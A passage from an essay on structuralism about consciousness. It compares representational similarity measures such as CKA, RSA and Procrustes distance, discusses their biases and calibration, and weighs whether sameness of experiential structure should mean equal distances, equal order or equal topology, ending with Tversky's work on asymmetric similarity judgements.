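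*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger benchmark, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Each of its six tests has its own standard of similarity. Two check whether a measure follows differences between networks, one in their accuracy and the other in their individual answers. Three use groups of networks with different training, and networks should be more similar to others in their own group than to those in another. Depending on the test, the groups differ in whether they learned from correct or random labels, could rely on a giveaway feature planted in the data, or trained on altered versions of their inputs. The remaining test checks whether similarity between the layers of a network declines as they get further apart.

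The benchmark needs several standards because, as Klabunde and colleagues argue, there is no general ground truth that a similarity measure should reproduce. A measure can therefore be best only for a particular purpose. None of the six tests suits the structuralist's purpose, because none compares a measure with judgements of how similar things look. Two systems could perform a task equally well and still differ in which stimuli they treat as similar. A structuralist can use these benchmarks to learn which changes a measure misses, but not to decide which measure correctly captures similarity in experience.

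### Dominant directions and stray items

Ding and colleagues explain that CKA missed the deleted components because its squared terms let the directions with the most variation dominate the score. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as close to canonical correlation analysis with extra weight on those directions.

This could mislead someone comparing colour experiences. Suppose a system's responses to a set of colours have a spread of 10 along a lightness direction and a spread of 3 along each of two further directions, which together contain the hue circle. A second system has the same lightness direction but no hue directions. Linear CKA between them is 100/√(100² + 9² + 9²), or about 0.99. The scaled Procrustes distance is 0.40, about the same as between systems A and B in the earlier example. The second system cannot tell a red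 from a green of equal lightness, so a structuralist would hardly say the two share a colour structure, yet a CKA of 0.99 looks like an almost perfect match.

The same weighting affects comparisons of brain regions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which studies how people perceive scenes, repeats its main analyses with several measures. Its scores from CKA correlated at 0.91 with those from RSA using Pearson's correlation, but CKA gave relatively higher scores to the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, and lower ones to early visual areas. The study attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components, which are often stronger in high-level areas. A researcher who applies the structural constraint proposed by Fink and colleagues, looking for the region that best matches colour experience, might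 therefore favour a high-level region partly because of the measure.

A few stray items can also dominate a CKA score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) changed the CKA score by modifying networks' internal responses, without substantially changing how the networks behaved. CKA is sensitive, for example, to shifting some items relative to the rest. Suppose 1,000 items are scattered evenly in 50 dimensions, and 20 of them move together very far in one direction. The gap between the two clusters then accounts for nearly all the variation in the new arrangement, and CKA between the old and new arrangements drops to about 0.01. Rank-based RSA stays at about 0.92, because 96 per cent of the pairs keep their distances.

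*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports tests of this kind on random points and on an image network's responses, with 2 per cent of the points altered, and argues that a reliable measure should stay close to 1. It also derives limits on how much the score can change for measures that use only the order of distances. These limits depend only on the proportion of altered points. A structuralist who thinks the sizes of distances matter can reject this standard, since it is a real difference in structure if one colour is extremely unlike all the others. But a score of 0.01 would still be misleading if 98 per cent of the colours were arranged exactly as before.

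### High scores by chance

CKA's chance baseline, which rises with the number of neurons per item, is a particular problem in brain imaging. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out, each scan yields many measurements, but experiments are costly, so there are few stimuli. For two systems of pure noise with *p* neurons each and *n* items, CKA is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*). With 1,000 neurons and 100 items, that is 0.91. This happens because randomly placed items in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so any two such arrangements have nearly the same distances, whatever systems produced them.

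This bias bears on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim about artificial networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks process images and others text. Part of the evidence was that larger models got higher similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues object that larger models would tend to get higher scores even without converging. They are wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Having more pairs to choose from raises the best score expected by chance.

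Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA still tends to 1 as two systems get wider, even if they share only part of their signal, when the number of items stays fixed.

They call their remedy of shuffling the labels null calibration, and they apply it to the whole search for the best match. For images and captions, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *s*.
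2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle for all layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.70 would give a calibrated score of 0.33. Keeping the highest score from every shuffle is essential. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest score still inflated the results.

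They applied the method to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. The table gives, for each measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability, before and after calibration. The Procrustes correlations come from only 48 pairings.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects the bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
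| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Measures that use all the distances lose much of the trend for better models to be more alike, while those that use only neighbourhoods keep it. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the corrected version of CKA shows no trend. The vision and language models were still related, since all 204 pairings stayed significantly above chance on both kinds of measure.

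### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are, a view they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Since calibration corrects for chance similarity, the remaining disagreement between Procrustes and nearest neighbours is largely about what counts as sameness. The results give a structuralist a good deal of evidence for convergence if sameness requires only matching neighbourhoods, but little if it requires matching distances.

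The neighbourhood criterion is weaker, because matching distances guarantee matching neighbours but not the reverse. RSA falls between the two in strictness. Gröger and colleagues do not report whether RSA scores rise with capability, so it remains open whether better models also agree more about the order of the larger distances.

The evidence that models disagree even about short distances is less secure. It comes from CKA with a very narrow kernel, which counts two items as similar only if they are extremely close. Raw scores near 1 fell to about 0 after calibration. But if the kernel is so narrow that almost every item counts as similar only to itself, the two tables of similarities will be nearly identical for any two models, and shuffling will hardly change them. A calibrated score of 0 may then mean that the test could not detect agreement. Narrow kernels also need a lot of data, and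 Gröger and colleagues had only 1,024 images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that CKA with a narrow kernel varied more with the choice of images than linear CKA did, even with 30,000 images per sample instead of 10,000.

### Near-perfect and middling scores

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give reasons to worry less about the choice of measure. One is a proof that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, some rotation and rescaling must lay one system closely over the other. Let *c* be the CKA score, *Y* the centred table of the system one is trying to match, and *L* = *YY*ᵀ its inner-product matrix. Their result implies that

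misfit² / ‖*Y*‖² ≤ (‖*L*‖ / ‖*Y*‖²) × √(2*r*(1 − *c*)).

The left side is the share of the system's variation that the best fit leaves unexplained. On the right, *r* is the number of independent directions in which the two inner-product matrices still differ after rescaling, and the factor in brackets is at most 1.

In the lightness and hue example, *r* is 3 and *c* is 0.992, so the guarantee is that at most 19 per cent of the variation remains unexplained. The true figure is 15 per cent, which is all the variation due to hue. The guarantee holds, but the unexplained part could still include everything that interests a structuralist. The guarantee also weakens as *r* grows. If the differences were spread over 100 directions and the factor in brackets stayed the same, CKA would have to reach about 0.9998 to guarantee an equally good fit. The guarantee covers only the items tested, so a high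 score on a few stimuli does not show that whole quality spaces match.

When scores are further from 1, CKA and Procrustes can diverge more, because CKA gives more weight to the dominant shared directions. The choice between them therefore matters most at middling scores. Other measures also diverge in that range. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models with brain data by Soni and colleagues, in which RSA and CKA scores had a correlation of only 0.64. Switching measures could easily change which model ranks as the most brain-like.

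Yamins and Nayebi argue more broadly that networks have few ways to succeed at hard tasks. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron in the earlier layer, then the neurons in that layer must also match one to one. A loose criterion and a very strict one would then agree. They grant that brains may not meet the conditions of their theorems, some of which exclude redundant neurons, and that this question is still open.

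Without such conditions, two systems can be the same by one criterion and almost entirely different by another. Yamins and Nayebi describe two networks that use the same two features of a stimulus. One has *M* neurons that all respond to the first feature and one neuron that responds to the second, while the other has one neuron for the first and *M* for the second. The next layer can compensate for the copies, so both networks produce the same output, and a linear map converts either network's responses into the other's. But if the features are independent and have equal variance, CKA between the networks is 2*M*/(*M*² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred.

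This disagreement would remain with more stimuli or a correction for chance, because the two networks have different distances between stimuli. Having *M* copies of a neuron multiplies distances along its feature by √*M*. If felt similarity follows distance across all the neurons, the networks differ in structure. If the extra copies make no difference to experience, the networks have the same structure, and a researcher should remove the copies before measuring distances.

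## Should sameness mean equal distances, equal order or equal topology?

Suppose two people have each rated how different pairs of colours look, and nobody disputes what the ratings mean. How much must their ratings have in common for the two people to count as sharing a structure? The table below lists five answers, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Criterion | What the matching must keep | What someone who adopts it must hold |
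|---|---|---|
| Isometry | Every dissimilarity | Felt differences have sizes, in the same unit for everyone |
| Isometry up to scale | The ratios between dissimilarities | Felt differences have sizes, but only relative to one another |
| Order equivalence | Which pairs are more alike than which others | Only "more alike" and "less alike" are real |
| Topological equivalence | Continuity and connectedness | All that matters is which experiences shade into which |
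| Bare one-to-one matching | The number of experiences | All that matters is how many experiences there are |

Two structures that meet one criterion also meet all those below it, except that order equivalence guarantees topological equivalence only if very small dissimilarities in either structure correspond to very small ones in the other.

A criterion is too lax if it counts obviously different structures as the same, and too strict if two people fail it because of something unrelated to their experience, such as how they use a rating scale. A structuralist should therefore want the strictest criterion that compares only relations belonging to experience.

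### Do felt differences have sizes?

Isometry requires a common unit. Rating scales can't supply one, because if you rate colours from 0 to 10 and I rate them from 0 to 5, our numbers differ even if our experiences don't. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, show that the problem is general. If a distance function *d* describes a set of experiences, then so does *C* × *d* for any positive number *C*, and the axioms for a metric give no reason to prefer one of these functions over the others. Rosenthal's just noticeable differences would provide a unit, but then anyone with sharper discrimination would automatically have larger distances between their experiences.

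The best argument for isometry is that overall size seems to matter. Someone might see all hues as closer together than you do, with the proportions among them unchanged. If we ignore scale, this person's hue circle is the same as yours, yet the world looks duller to them. A defender of isometry up to scale can reply that black and white still look as different to this person as they do to you, so the proportions of the whole colour space have changed. This reply is good, but it works only if the comparison includes black and white and rescales everything by a single factor. A researcher who tests only hues and divides each dissimilarity matrix by its largest entry will miss the difference.

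Both versions of isometry assume that felt differences have sizes. The measurement scales that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946 help to make this assumption precise. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as the finishing order in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps in the numbers stand for equal steps in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a natural zero, so we can say that one thing is twice as long as another. Dissimilarity has a natural zero, since an experience does not differ from itself. If felt dissimilarities had interval structure, they would therefore also have ratio structure, and isometry up to scale would make sense. If they are merely ordinal, there is no fact about whether red differs from green 4.5 times as much as from orange, even though the earlier table rates these differences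 9 and 2.

People's willingness to give such numbers doesn't show that felt similarity comes in amounts. Researchers have the same dispute about happiness surveys and depression scales. Those who are optimistic about measuring such attributes point out that early thermoscopes showed only whether one thing was warmer than another, and that thermometers later measured by how much. Larroulet Philippi argues in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that pessimists can win outright only with the "quantity objection", according to which the problem lies in the attributes themselves and not in how researchers measure them. If that is true of felt similarity, better questionnaires won't make it possible to measure how much two experiences differ.

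A model of experience can use distances without treating their sizes as meaningful. In *Modeling Mental Qualities*, Lee (2021) assumes that similarity requires a metric, but he requires only that identical qualities be at distance 0 and that a quality be closer to a second than to a third if it is more like the second. Any other metric that puts the distances in the same order also meets these requirements.

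Lee is more explicit about precision, another feature of experience. An object may look crimson in the centre of your vision but only red, and no particular shade of red, at the edge. He represents each quality by a region of the quality space instead of a point, with larger regions for less precise qualities. To compare the precision of two qualities, he divides the size of the smaller region by the size of the larger. He says this doesn't commit him to ratios in precision itself, because only the order of the results has to correspond to anything in experience. The same can be true of similarity, where distances may only be a convenient way of recording an order.

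### How much does order fix?

Order equivalence has the advantage that people can judge directly which of two colours is more like a third. It is also unaffected by differences in how people use rating scales, as long as each person gives higher numbers to pairs that look more different.

Systems A and B from the earlier example seem to be a counterexample. Their items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in A and at 0, 1, 2.1 and 100 in B, and the six distances have the same order in both. If these were experiences, someone with structure B would have three that were nearly alike and a fourth that was very different from them, which doesn't seem at all like having structure A.

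But this depends on there being only four items. Suppose we add an item *e* to A at position 5, halfway between *c* and *d* and closer to *c* than *a* is. No item in B could match it, because that item would have to be equally far from *c* and *d*, and less than 2.1 from *c*, which is the distance between *a* and *c* in B. Then *c* and *d* would be less than 4.2 apart, but they are 97.9 apart. So with a fifth item, order alone distinguishes the two structures.

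Roger Shepard discovered in 1962 that this happens quite generally. If items lie in a space with few dimensions, and there are enough of them, the ranks of their pairwise distances nearly fix the distances themselves, apart from overall scale. In 1964 Joseph Kruskal turned the idea into a standard procedure. It moves points around to minimise a quantity called stress,

stress = √(Σ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̂*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ*d*ᵢⱼ²),

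where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the map, and the *d̂*ᵢⱼ are the numbers closest to those distances that have the same order as the person's judgements. Stress is 0 when the map reproduces the order perfectly.

Shades of grey are the easiest example of why this works. Suppose they lie on a line from black at 0 to white at 1, with a certain dark grey at 0.3. If someone judges the dark grey more like black than white, we know only that it is between 0 and 0.5. Now add a middle grey that looks equally far from black and white, which must be at 0.5. The dark grey looks more like the middle grey than like black, so it must be above 0.25. Next, add the grey halfway between black and the middle grey, at 0.25. The dark grey looks more like this new one than like the middle grey, so it must be below 0.375. Each further halfway grey halves the range again. If both people's greys form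 an unbroken line, any matching that keeps the order of the distances must send halfway points to halfway points. It therefore keeps all the proportions, so order equivalence amounts to isometry up to scale.

The same principle applies to colours, which need three dimensions. If we ignore position, orientation and scale, 113 numbers determine an arrangement of 40 colours, and there are 780 dissimilarities to rank. For four colours, there are 5 such numbers and only 6 dissimilarities, so the ranks constrain the arrangement far less.

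Recovering distances from their order depends on assuming that the space has few dimensions and that distances add up along straight lines. Taking the square root of every distance in A keeps the order and gives another valid metric, but *b* is then no longer on a straight line between *a* and *c*, because 1 + 1.41 is more than 1.73. With enough dimensions, the order hardly constrains the distances. For example, four colours can be arranged in three dimensions so that all six distances are between 1 and 1.06, in any order. This strengthens Kleiner's objection that multidimensional scaling supplies distances the subject never gave. One could respond by testing whether people's judgements have the additive structure that the scaling assumes. Lee cites work by Beals, Krantz and Tversky from 1968 on when ordinal judgements yield a metric. Whether human judgements meet even the basic axioms is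 a separate question.

If they do have that structure, the choice between order and distance matters more when fewer experiences belong to it. On Fleming and Shea's whole-structure view, every colour a person could see belongs to the structure. The colours are then so densely packed that the order of the distances nearly fixes their proportions, and the two criteria almost coincide. On the instantiated-relations view, only the experiences a person is having now count, and these may include just a few colours. Someone who holds that view therefore has to decide whether the sizes of the distances matter as well as their order. In experiments, equal order among nine colours is much weaker evidence of a common structure than equal order among ninety.

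Order equivalence can be stricter or weaker, depending on which comparisons have to match. Suppose a third person gives the same ratings as in the earlier table, but with two of them swapped, so that red–orange is 4 and green–blue is 2. This person agrees with the first on every comparison between pairs that share a colour, such as whether red is more like orange or blue. They disagree only about whether red and orange are more alike than green and blue. Rank-based RSA gives them 0.94 instead of 1. It isn't obvious that people experience comparisons between pairs with no colour in common, rather than working them out. This matters less in a dense set of colours, where chains of comparisons that share a colour can link such pairs.

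The order of similarities may also be incomplete. Lee distinguishes similarity in qualitative character from similarity in precision. A sharply seen blue might be as similar in qualitative character to a vaguely seen green as to a sharply seen one, but more similar in precision to the sharp one. Lee doubts that the two kinds of similarity can be objectively combined into one. If he is right, some pairs of experiences can't be ranked by overall similarity, and a researcher who ranks every pair is adding an order that isn't there.

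### What stays the same when a ring is stretched?

Supporters of topological equivalence hold that the character of a colour depends on which colours it shades into, not on how similar those colours are. The best argument for this view is that topology captures large differences between kinds of experience but stays the same despite small differences between people. Hues form a closed ring, while lightness forms a line with two ends. Two people may disagree about how different orange looks from yellow and still agree that red leads through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.

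However, a ring of hues is still a ring after uneven stretching. If red is at 0 degrees, orange at 45 and green at 180, orange is much closer to red than to green. Stretching the arc between red and orange and squeezing the arc between orange and green can move orange to 150 degrees. The ring is still closed and the hues are in the same order, but orange is now five times as far from red as from green. Structuralists start from facts about similarity, such as that orange is more like red than like green, so they can't treat these two rings as the same.

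Topology also fails to separate some kinds of experience. If you slowly turn a bar, its orientation changes continuously and returns to where it started after half a turn. The orientations we see therefore form a ring, as hues do, so the two are topologically equivalent.

Experimenters also can't test topological equivalence directly. In any finite set of distinct stimuli, a gap separates each item from the others, so twelve hues have the same topology as any other twelve things. Persistent homology avoids this problem only by using the distances between the hues, and the conclusion that hues form a ring is an inference about untested colours between the tested ones.

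### Newman's objection

A one-to-one matching between two systems' experiences is at most a necessary condition for sharing a structure. If one person can experience more colours than another, no one-to-one matching can include them all. Such a matching can't be sufficient on its own, because twelve hues would then have the same structure as the twelve notes of an octave.

In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that, for any structure, a collection with the right number of members has some system of relations with that structure. Saying that such a system exists therefore tells us only how many members the collection has. Newman's argument implies that structuralism may be unable to demand more than the right number of members.

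We can pair each of the four colours rated earlier with a different cough, and define the "distance" between two coughs as the rated dissimilarity of their paired colours. The coughs then have exactly the same structure as the colours, with every distance equal. The objection therefore applies to isometry as much as to the laxer criteria, because requiring equal distances does not prevent such matches if we may choose what counts as distance.

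Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, considers how the problem arises for the brain. He gives the example of a set of objects about which we know only that a relation ">" orders them. The symbol could mean "greater than", but it could just as well mean "older than" or "more jealous than". Lyre thinks that a brain is in a similar position. The senses turn whatever reaches them, whether light, sound or chemicals, into nerve impulses, and the brain receives only differences in the impulses' rate and timing. It would then seem unable to know anything about the outside causes except how many there are. Lyre's solution relies on relations in space and time, together with what he calls sensory intersections.

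Relations in time are a promising choice because nobody can define them at will. One nerve impulse either comes before another or it doesn't. But they can't fully answer the objection when comparing two people's quality spaces, because the relation that matters there is felt similarity, which isn't a relation in space or time. The structuralist has to name felt similarity as the relation that both structures must share.

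This concession is a bigger problem for some structuralists than for others. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink distinguish methodological structuralists, who think that science can give us knowledge only of the structure of consciousness, from ontic structuralists, who think that consciousness is nothing but structure. Methodological structuralists can take felt similarity for granted and study its pattern, but ontic structuralists also need to explain, in purely structural terms, what makes a relation one of felt similarity.

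### Which relations belong to experience?

Kleiner and Ludwig offer a test that excludes made-up relations like the distance between coughs. They observe that earlier proposals effectively required only that a structure's elements be aspects of experience, such as colour qualities, and that the structure satisfy the relevant axioms. These conditions are far too permissive. For example, any set of colours can be given a topology in which every colour stands apart from all the others, or one that divides the colours into just two parts. Both topologies meet the conditions, but they are incompatible, and one can construct them without knowing anything about how colours look.

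Their own definition adds a requirement about what happens when experience changes. A variation, in their sense, replaces one experience with another and maps aspects of the first to aspects of the second, though some aspects may disappear and others may be new. A relation *S* belongs to the structure of experience only if there is an aspect of experience that behaves exactly as *S* does:

a variation changes the aspect ⇔ the variation does not preserve *S*.

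This must hold for every variation and for all the items that *S* relates.

When we compare two colour chips with a fixed reference chip, the left one may look less like the reference than the right one does. According to Kleiner and Ludwig, this relative similarity is itself an aspect of our experience. If we swap the colours of the two chips, the left one no longer looks less similar to the reference, so the aspect changes, and the swap does not preserve the order. If we replace both colours with others in the same order, the aspect and the order both stay the same. The relation "less similar to the reference than" therefore passes the test. It is a strict partial order, which means that no colour is less similar to the reference than itself, no two colours are each less similar than the other, and if one is less similar than a second and the second less similar than a third, the first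 is less similar than the third. Kleiner and Ludwig assume the last condition and say that whether it holds is ultimately an empirical question.

Distances might pass as well, but a defender of distances must find an aspect of experience that changes whenever a distance changes, even if all the comparisons stay the same. Suppose we replace the left chip with one that looks much less like the reference. The order is as before, but the gap has widened, and we seem to see this. Someone who believes only in order can reply that we notice the widening by comparing the new chip with our memory of the old one, which is another judgement of order. We don't seem able to decide between these descriptions by introspection. The case for order doesn't depend on which is right, so order equivalence is the safer criterion for a structuralist. Testing it on many closely spaced stimuli recovers most of what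 isometry up to scale would add, provided the judgements have the additive structure described above.

Kleiner and Ludwig also propose a topology, based on the idea that we experience some things together, as parts of one whole. They suggest that in vision we experience the positions within a region as unified, and regions seem to combine and overlap as the axioms of a topology require. This gives the visual field a topology but doesn't give the hue circle one, because the hue circle joins colours that a person may never see together.

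A relation that passes the test is part of experience, but the test doesn't explain why experience has that relation. Kleiner gives a similar warning about structure-preserving maps from experience to the brain. Such a map only pairs up the points of two structures that are already given, so it doesn't show how experience would differ if the brain were different, which most accounts of scientific explanation require. Kleiner also points out that requiring such a map would rule out integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness. The theory uses an algorithm to derive the structure of an experience from a physical description of a system, and that algorithm is not a structure-preserving map. We shouldn't assume that such a map always relates experience to the brain merely because it would make structures easier to compare.

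### A shared ring and personal distances

Perhaps no single criterion suits every kind of experience. In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) argue that people share the topology of continuous attributes, such as hue or position, but that the distances between learned identities, such as "cat" and "dog", may differ from person to person. They assume that the structure of experience mirrors that of neural responses, the kind of assumption Kleiner questions.

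They start from symmetry. A group *G* is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all the ways of moving a picture across a screen. Let *f* be the function that takes a stimulus *x* to the brain's response. The function is equivariant if

*f*(*g*·*x*) = ρ(*g*)*f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in *G* and every stimulus *x*.

Here *g*·*x* is the transformed stimulus and ρ(*g*) is a corresponding transformation of neural responses. For example, if *g* moves a picture of a cat, recording the response to the moved picture gives the same result as recording the response to the original and then applying ρ(*g*) to it.

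Equivariance divides the possible responses into orbits. The orbit of a response *y* contains every response that one can reach from it by these transformations, for example all the responses to one cat at different positions. If we treat each orbit as a single point, we get another space, called the quotient space, in which one point stands for the cat and another for the dog. The whole arrangement is a principal bundle. Oizumi and colleagues apply it to several kinds of experience:

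| Experience | Transformations | Position on an orbit | Point in the quotient space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen objects | Movements across the visual field | Location | Identity, such as "cat" |
| Colours | Rotations of the hue circle | Hue | Saturation and lightness |
| Sounds | Shifts in pitch | Pitch | Timbre, such as that of a piano |

If no two transformations in *G* take *y* to the same response, each transformation corresponds to exactly one point on the orbit, so the orbit has the same topology as *G*. If a second person's responses are equivariant under the same group, their orbits also have the topology of *G* and therefore match the first person's. Under stricter conditions, the orbits also match in their distances and angles, up to a uniform distortion.

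Symmetry doesn't fix the distances in the quotient space. Oizumi and colleagues illustrate this with the letters A, M, V and W, which keep their identity when their colour changes. One person may learn to see M and W as similar, and another V and W. The researchers suggest that a common language may make such learned spaces more alike. The spaces may also be alike because the brain has to accommodate so many symmetries that it has little room left for differences.

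They therefore recommend comparing people in two stages. For attributes they suggest persistent homology, with GWOT for finer detail, and for identities they suggest RSA and GWOT. The GWOT results for attributes need careful interpretation because GWOT tests for equal distances, while the basic theory predicts only equal topology. Two hue circles with different distances would not refute the theory.

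The theory assumes that equivariance is exact, which Oizumi and colleagues describe as an idealisation. Real brains learn from noisy data, and any symmetry in their responses is approximate and may hold only for some stimuli. Engineers can already measure how far an artificial network departs from exact equivariance, and a recent method estimates this locally from recordings of many neurons. Oizumi and colleagues want to use exact equivariance as a baseline for such measurements. They call hue, pitch and position only plausible candidates, because nobody has yet derived the symmetries from perceptual data or identified the neural activity in question.

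For a single ring of hues, though, the topological prediction needs very little symmetry. If a person's responses vary smoothly with hue and no two hues produce the same response, the responses already form a closed ring. One can then define ρ(*g*) as the map that takes the response to each hue to the response to that hue rotated by *g*, which guarantees equivariance. The prediction fails if someone's brain gives the same response to different hues, as in some forms of colour blindness. It also doesn't cover greys, because rotating the hue circle leaves a grey unchanged, so its orbit is a single point.

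Equivariance is a stronger condition if ρ(*g*) has to preserve distances between responses. Any two hues separated by the same rotation would then be equally dissimilar, and two people's hue circles could agree in much more than topology. But every rotation of the hue circle would also be an automorphism, like the swap of red with orange in the four-colour table, so one person's spectrum could be a rotated version of another's.

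## Do human similarity judgements form a metric space?

Equal distances, equal order and equal topology are all criteria for comparing tables of dissimilarities, and researchers usually assume that the entries in those tables behave like distances. They do so only if they meet the axioms for a metric, which Procrustes distance meets when it compares whole systems. For a dissimilarity *d* and any experiences *a*, *b* and *c*, the axioms are:

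| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality | *d*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *d*(*a*, *a*) = 0 | Nothing differs from itself |
| Symmetry | *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*) | Red differs from orange as much as orange from red |
| Triangle inequality | *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*) | A detour is never shorter than the direct route |

Every distance-based comparison relies on at least some of these axioms. RSA ignores the diagonal and the lower half of each table, which loses no information only if minimality and symmetry hold. Straight-line distances always meet all three axioms, so they can't exactly reproduce ratings that violate one. This limits both the fitted coordinates that CKA and Procrustes normally need and a network's responses. GWOT accepts any table of numbers, but a score of 0 implies isometry only if the tables contain distances.

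### Judgements that depend on direction

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned all three axioms, especially symmetry. He noticed that people say an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse. To test whether judgements show the same asymmetry, he drew up 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of all the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed for one group. The average rating was higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "North Korea is similar to China" (*t*(20) = 2.92, *p* < 0.01).

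Countries are a poor test for a theory of experience, because people judge them by what they know about them. But Tversky found the same asymmetry with 16 pairs of geometric figures. In half of the pairs, the more salient figure had a better, more regular form, and in the other half it was more complex. Two groups of 67 people rated the less salient figure as more similar to the more salient one than the reverse.

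He also cites a colour experiment that Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. She fixed one colour at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a distance that matched how different it felt. They put pure red and an off-red closer together when the pure red was fixed than when the off-red was.

Tversky explains these results with his contrast model, which treats each item as a set of features. If *A* and *B* are the features of *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

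*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*).

Here *A* ∩ *B* contains the features the items share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumes that people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features count for more and α is greater than β.

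If *f* counts lines, the block letters F and E share three, E has one extra, and F has none. With invented weights of θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

Tversky and Yoav Cohen tested this kind of prediction without asking anyone to judge similarity. They showed 32 people two letters in succession, each for about a millisecond, and asked whether the letters were identical. Participants knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, but 12.4 per cent of the time when the other letter contained all the lines of the standard.

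### Is the asymmetry in the experience?

Carol Krumhansl replied in 1978 that asymmetric judgements are compatible with symmetric distances. In her distance-density model, the judged dissimilarity *j* is

*j*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*a*, *b*) + αδ(*a*) + βδ(*b*),

where *d* is an ordinary metric and δ(*a*) is the density of other items around *a*. If α and β differ, the judgement depends on direction even though the distance does not. Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries fit a still more general description, which he took from earlier work by Eric Holman. People have a symmetric similarity for each pair, and a bias attached to each item raises or lowers their answers.

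The contrast model turns out to have the same form. If the salience of a set of features is the sum of the salience of its members, the formula becomes

*S*(*a*, *b*) = (θ + α + β)*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A*) − β*f*(*B*).

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on a single item. All three models therefore make the same prediction about asymmetries, given a suitable rating scale. If we subtract the rating of *b* to *a* from the rating of *a* to *b*, and do the same for *b* and *c* and for *c* and *a*, the three differences add up to zero. An experiment that confirmed this would not show which model is right.

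The models differ in what they imply about experience. In Tversky's, the asymmetry depends on how the question is worded. He expects it to disappear if people rate how similar two things are "to each other", because neither is then the subject. Rewording the question presumably doesn't change how two colour chips look, which suggests that the asymmetry comes from the judgement rather than the experience. A defender of asymmetric experience could reply that attending to one chip changes how the pair looks. The letter experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the task made one letter the standard, and failing to tell two letters apart is not the same as experiencing them as similar.

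If Krumhansl is right, the asymmetry adds little to a structuralist's account, because the distances already determine how densely packed each region is. But the density depends on which items are counted. If they are all the colours a person can experience, density is a property of the quality space, but if only the colours in the experiment count, the asymmetry is a result of the experimenter's selection. Nosofsky's formula would be the same whether the biases arose in perception, in memory or in the choice of an answer.

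Researchers can check whether their data are symmetric even if they have only ordinal judgements. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index of how consistent such judgements are with treating the reference and comparison items alike. For example, suppose someone judges *a* more like *b* than *c*, *b* more like *c* than *a*, and *c* more like *a* than *b*. These judgements cannot be symmetric, because the dissimilarity *ab* would have to be smaller than *ac*, *ac* smaller than *bc*, and *bc* smaller than *ab*.

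Minimality also fails in some data. Tversky points out that people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as identical more reliably than other such pairs, and that in some experiments they identify an item as a different one more often than as itself. These results could occur even if no experience can differ from itself, because two presentations of the same stimulus may cause slightly different experiences, or people may misjudge experiences that are exactly alike.

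### The effects of context and task

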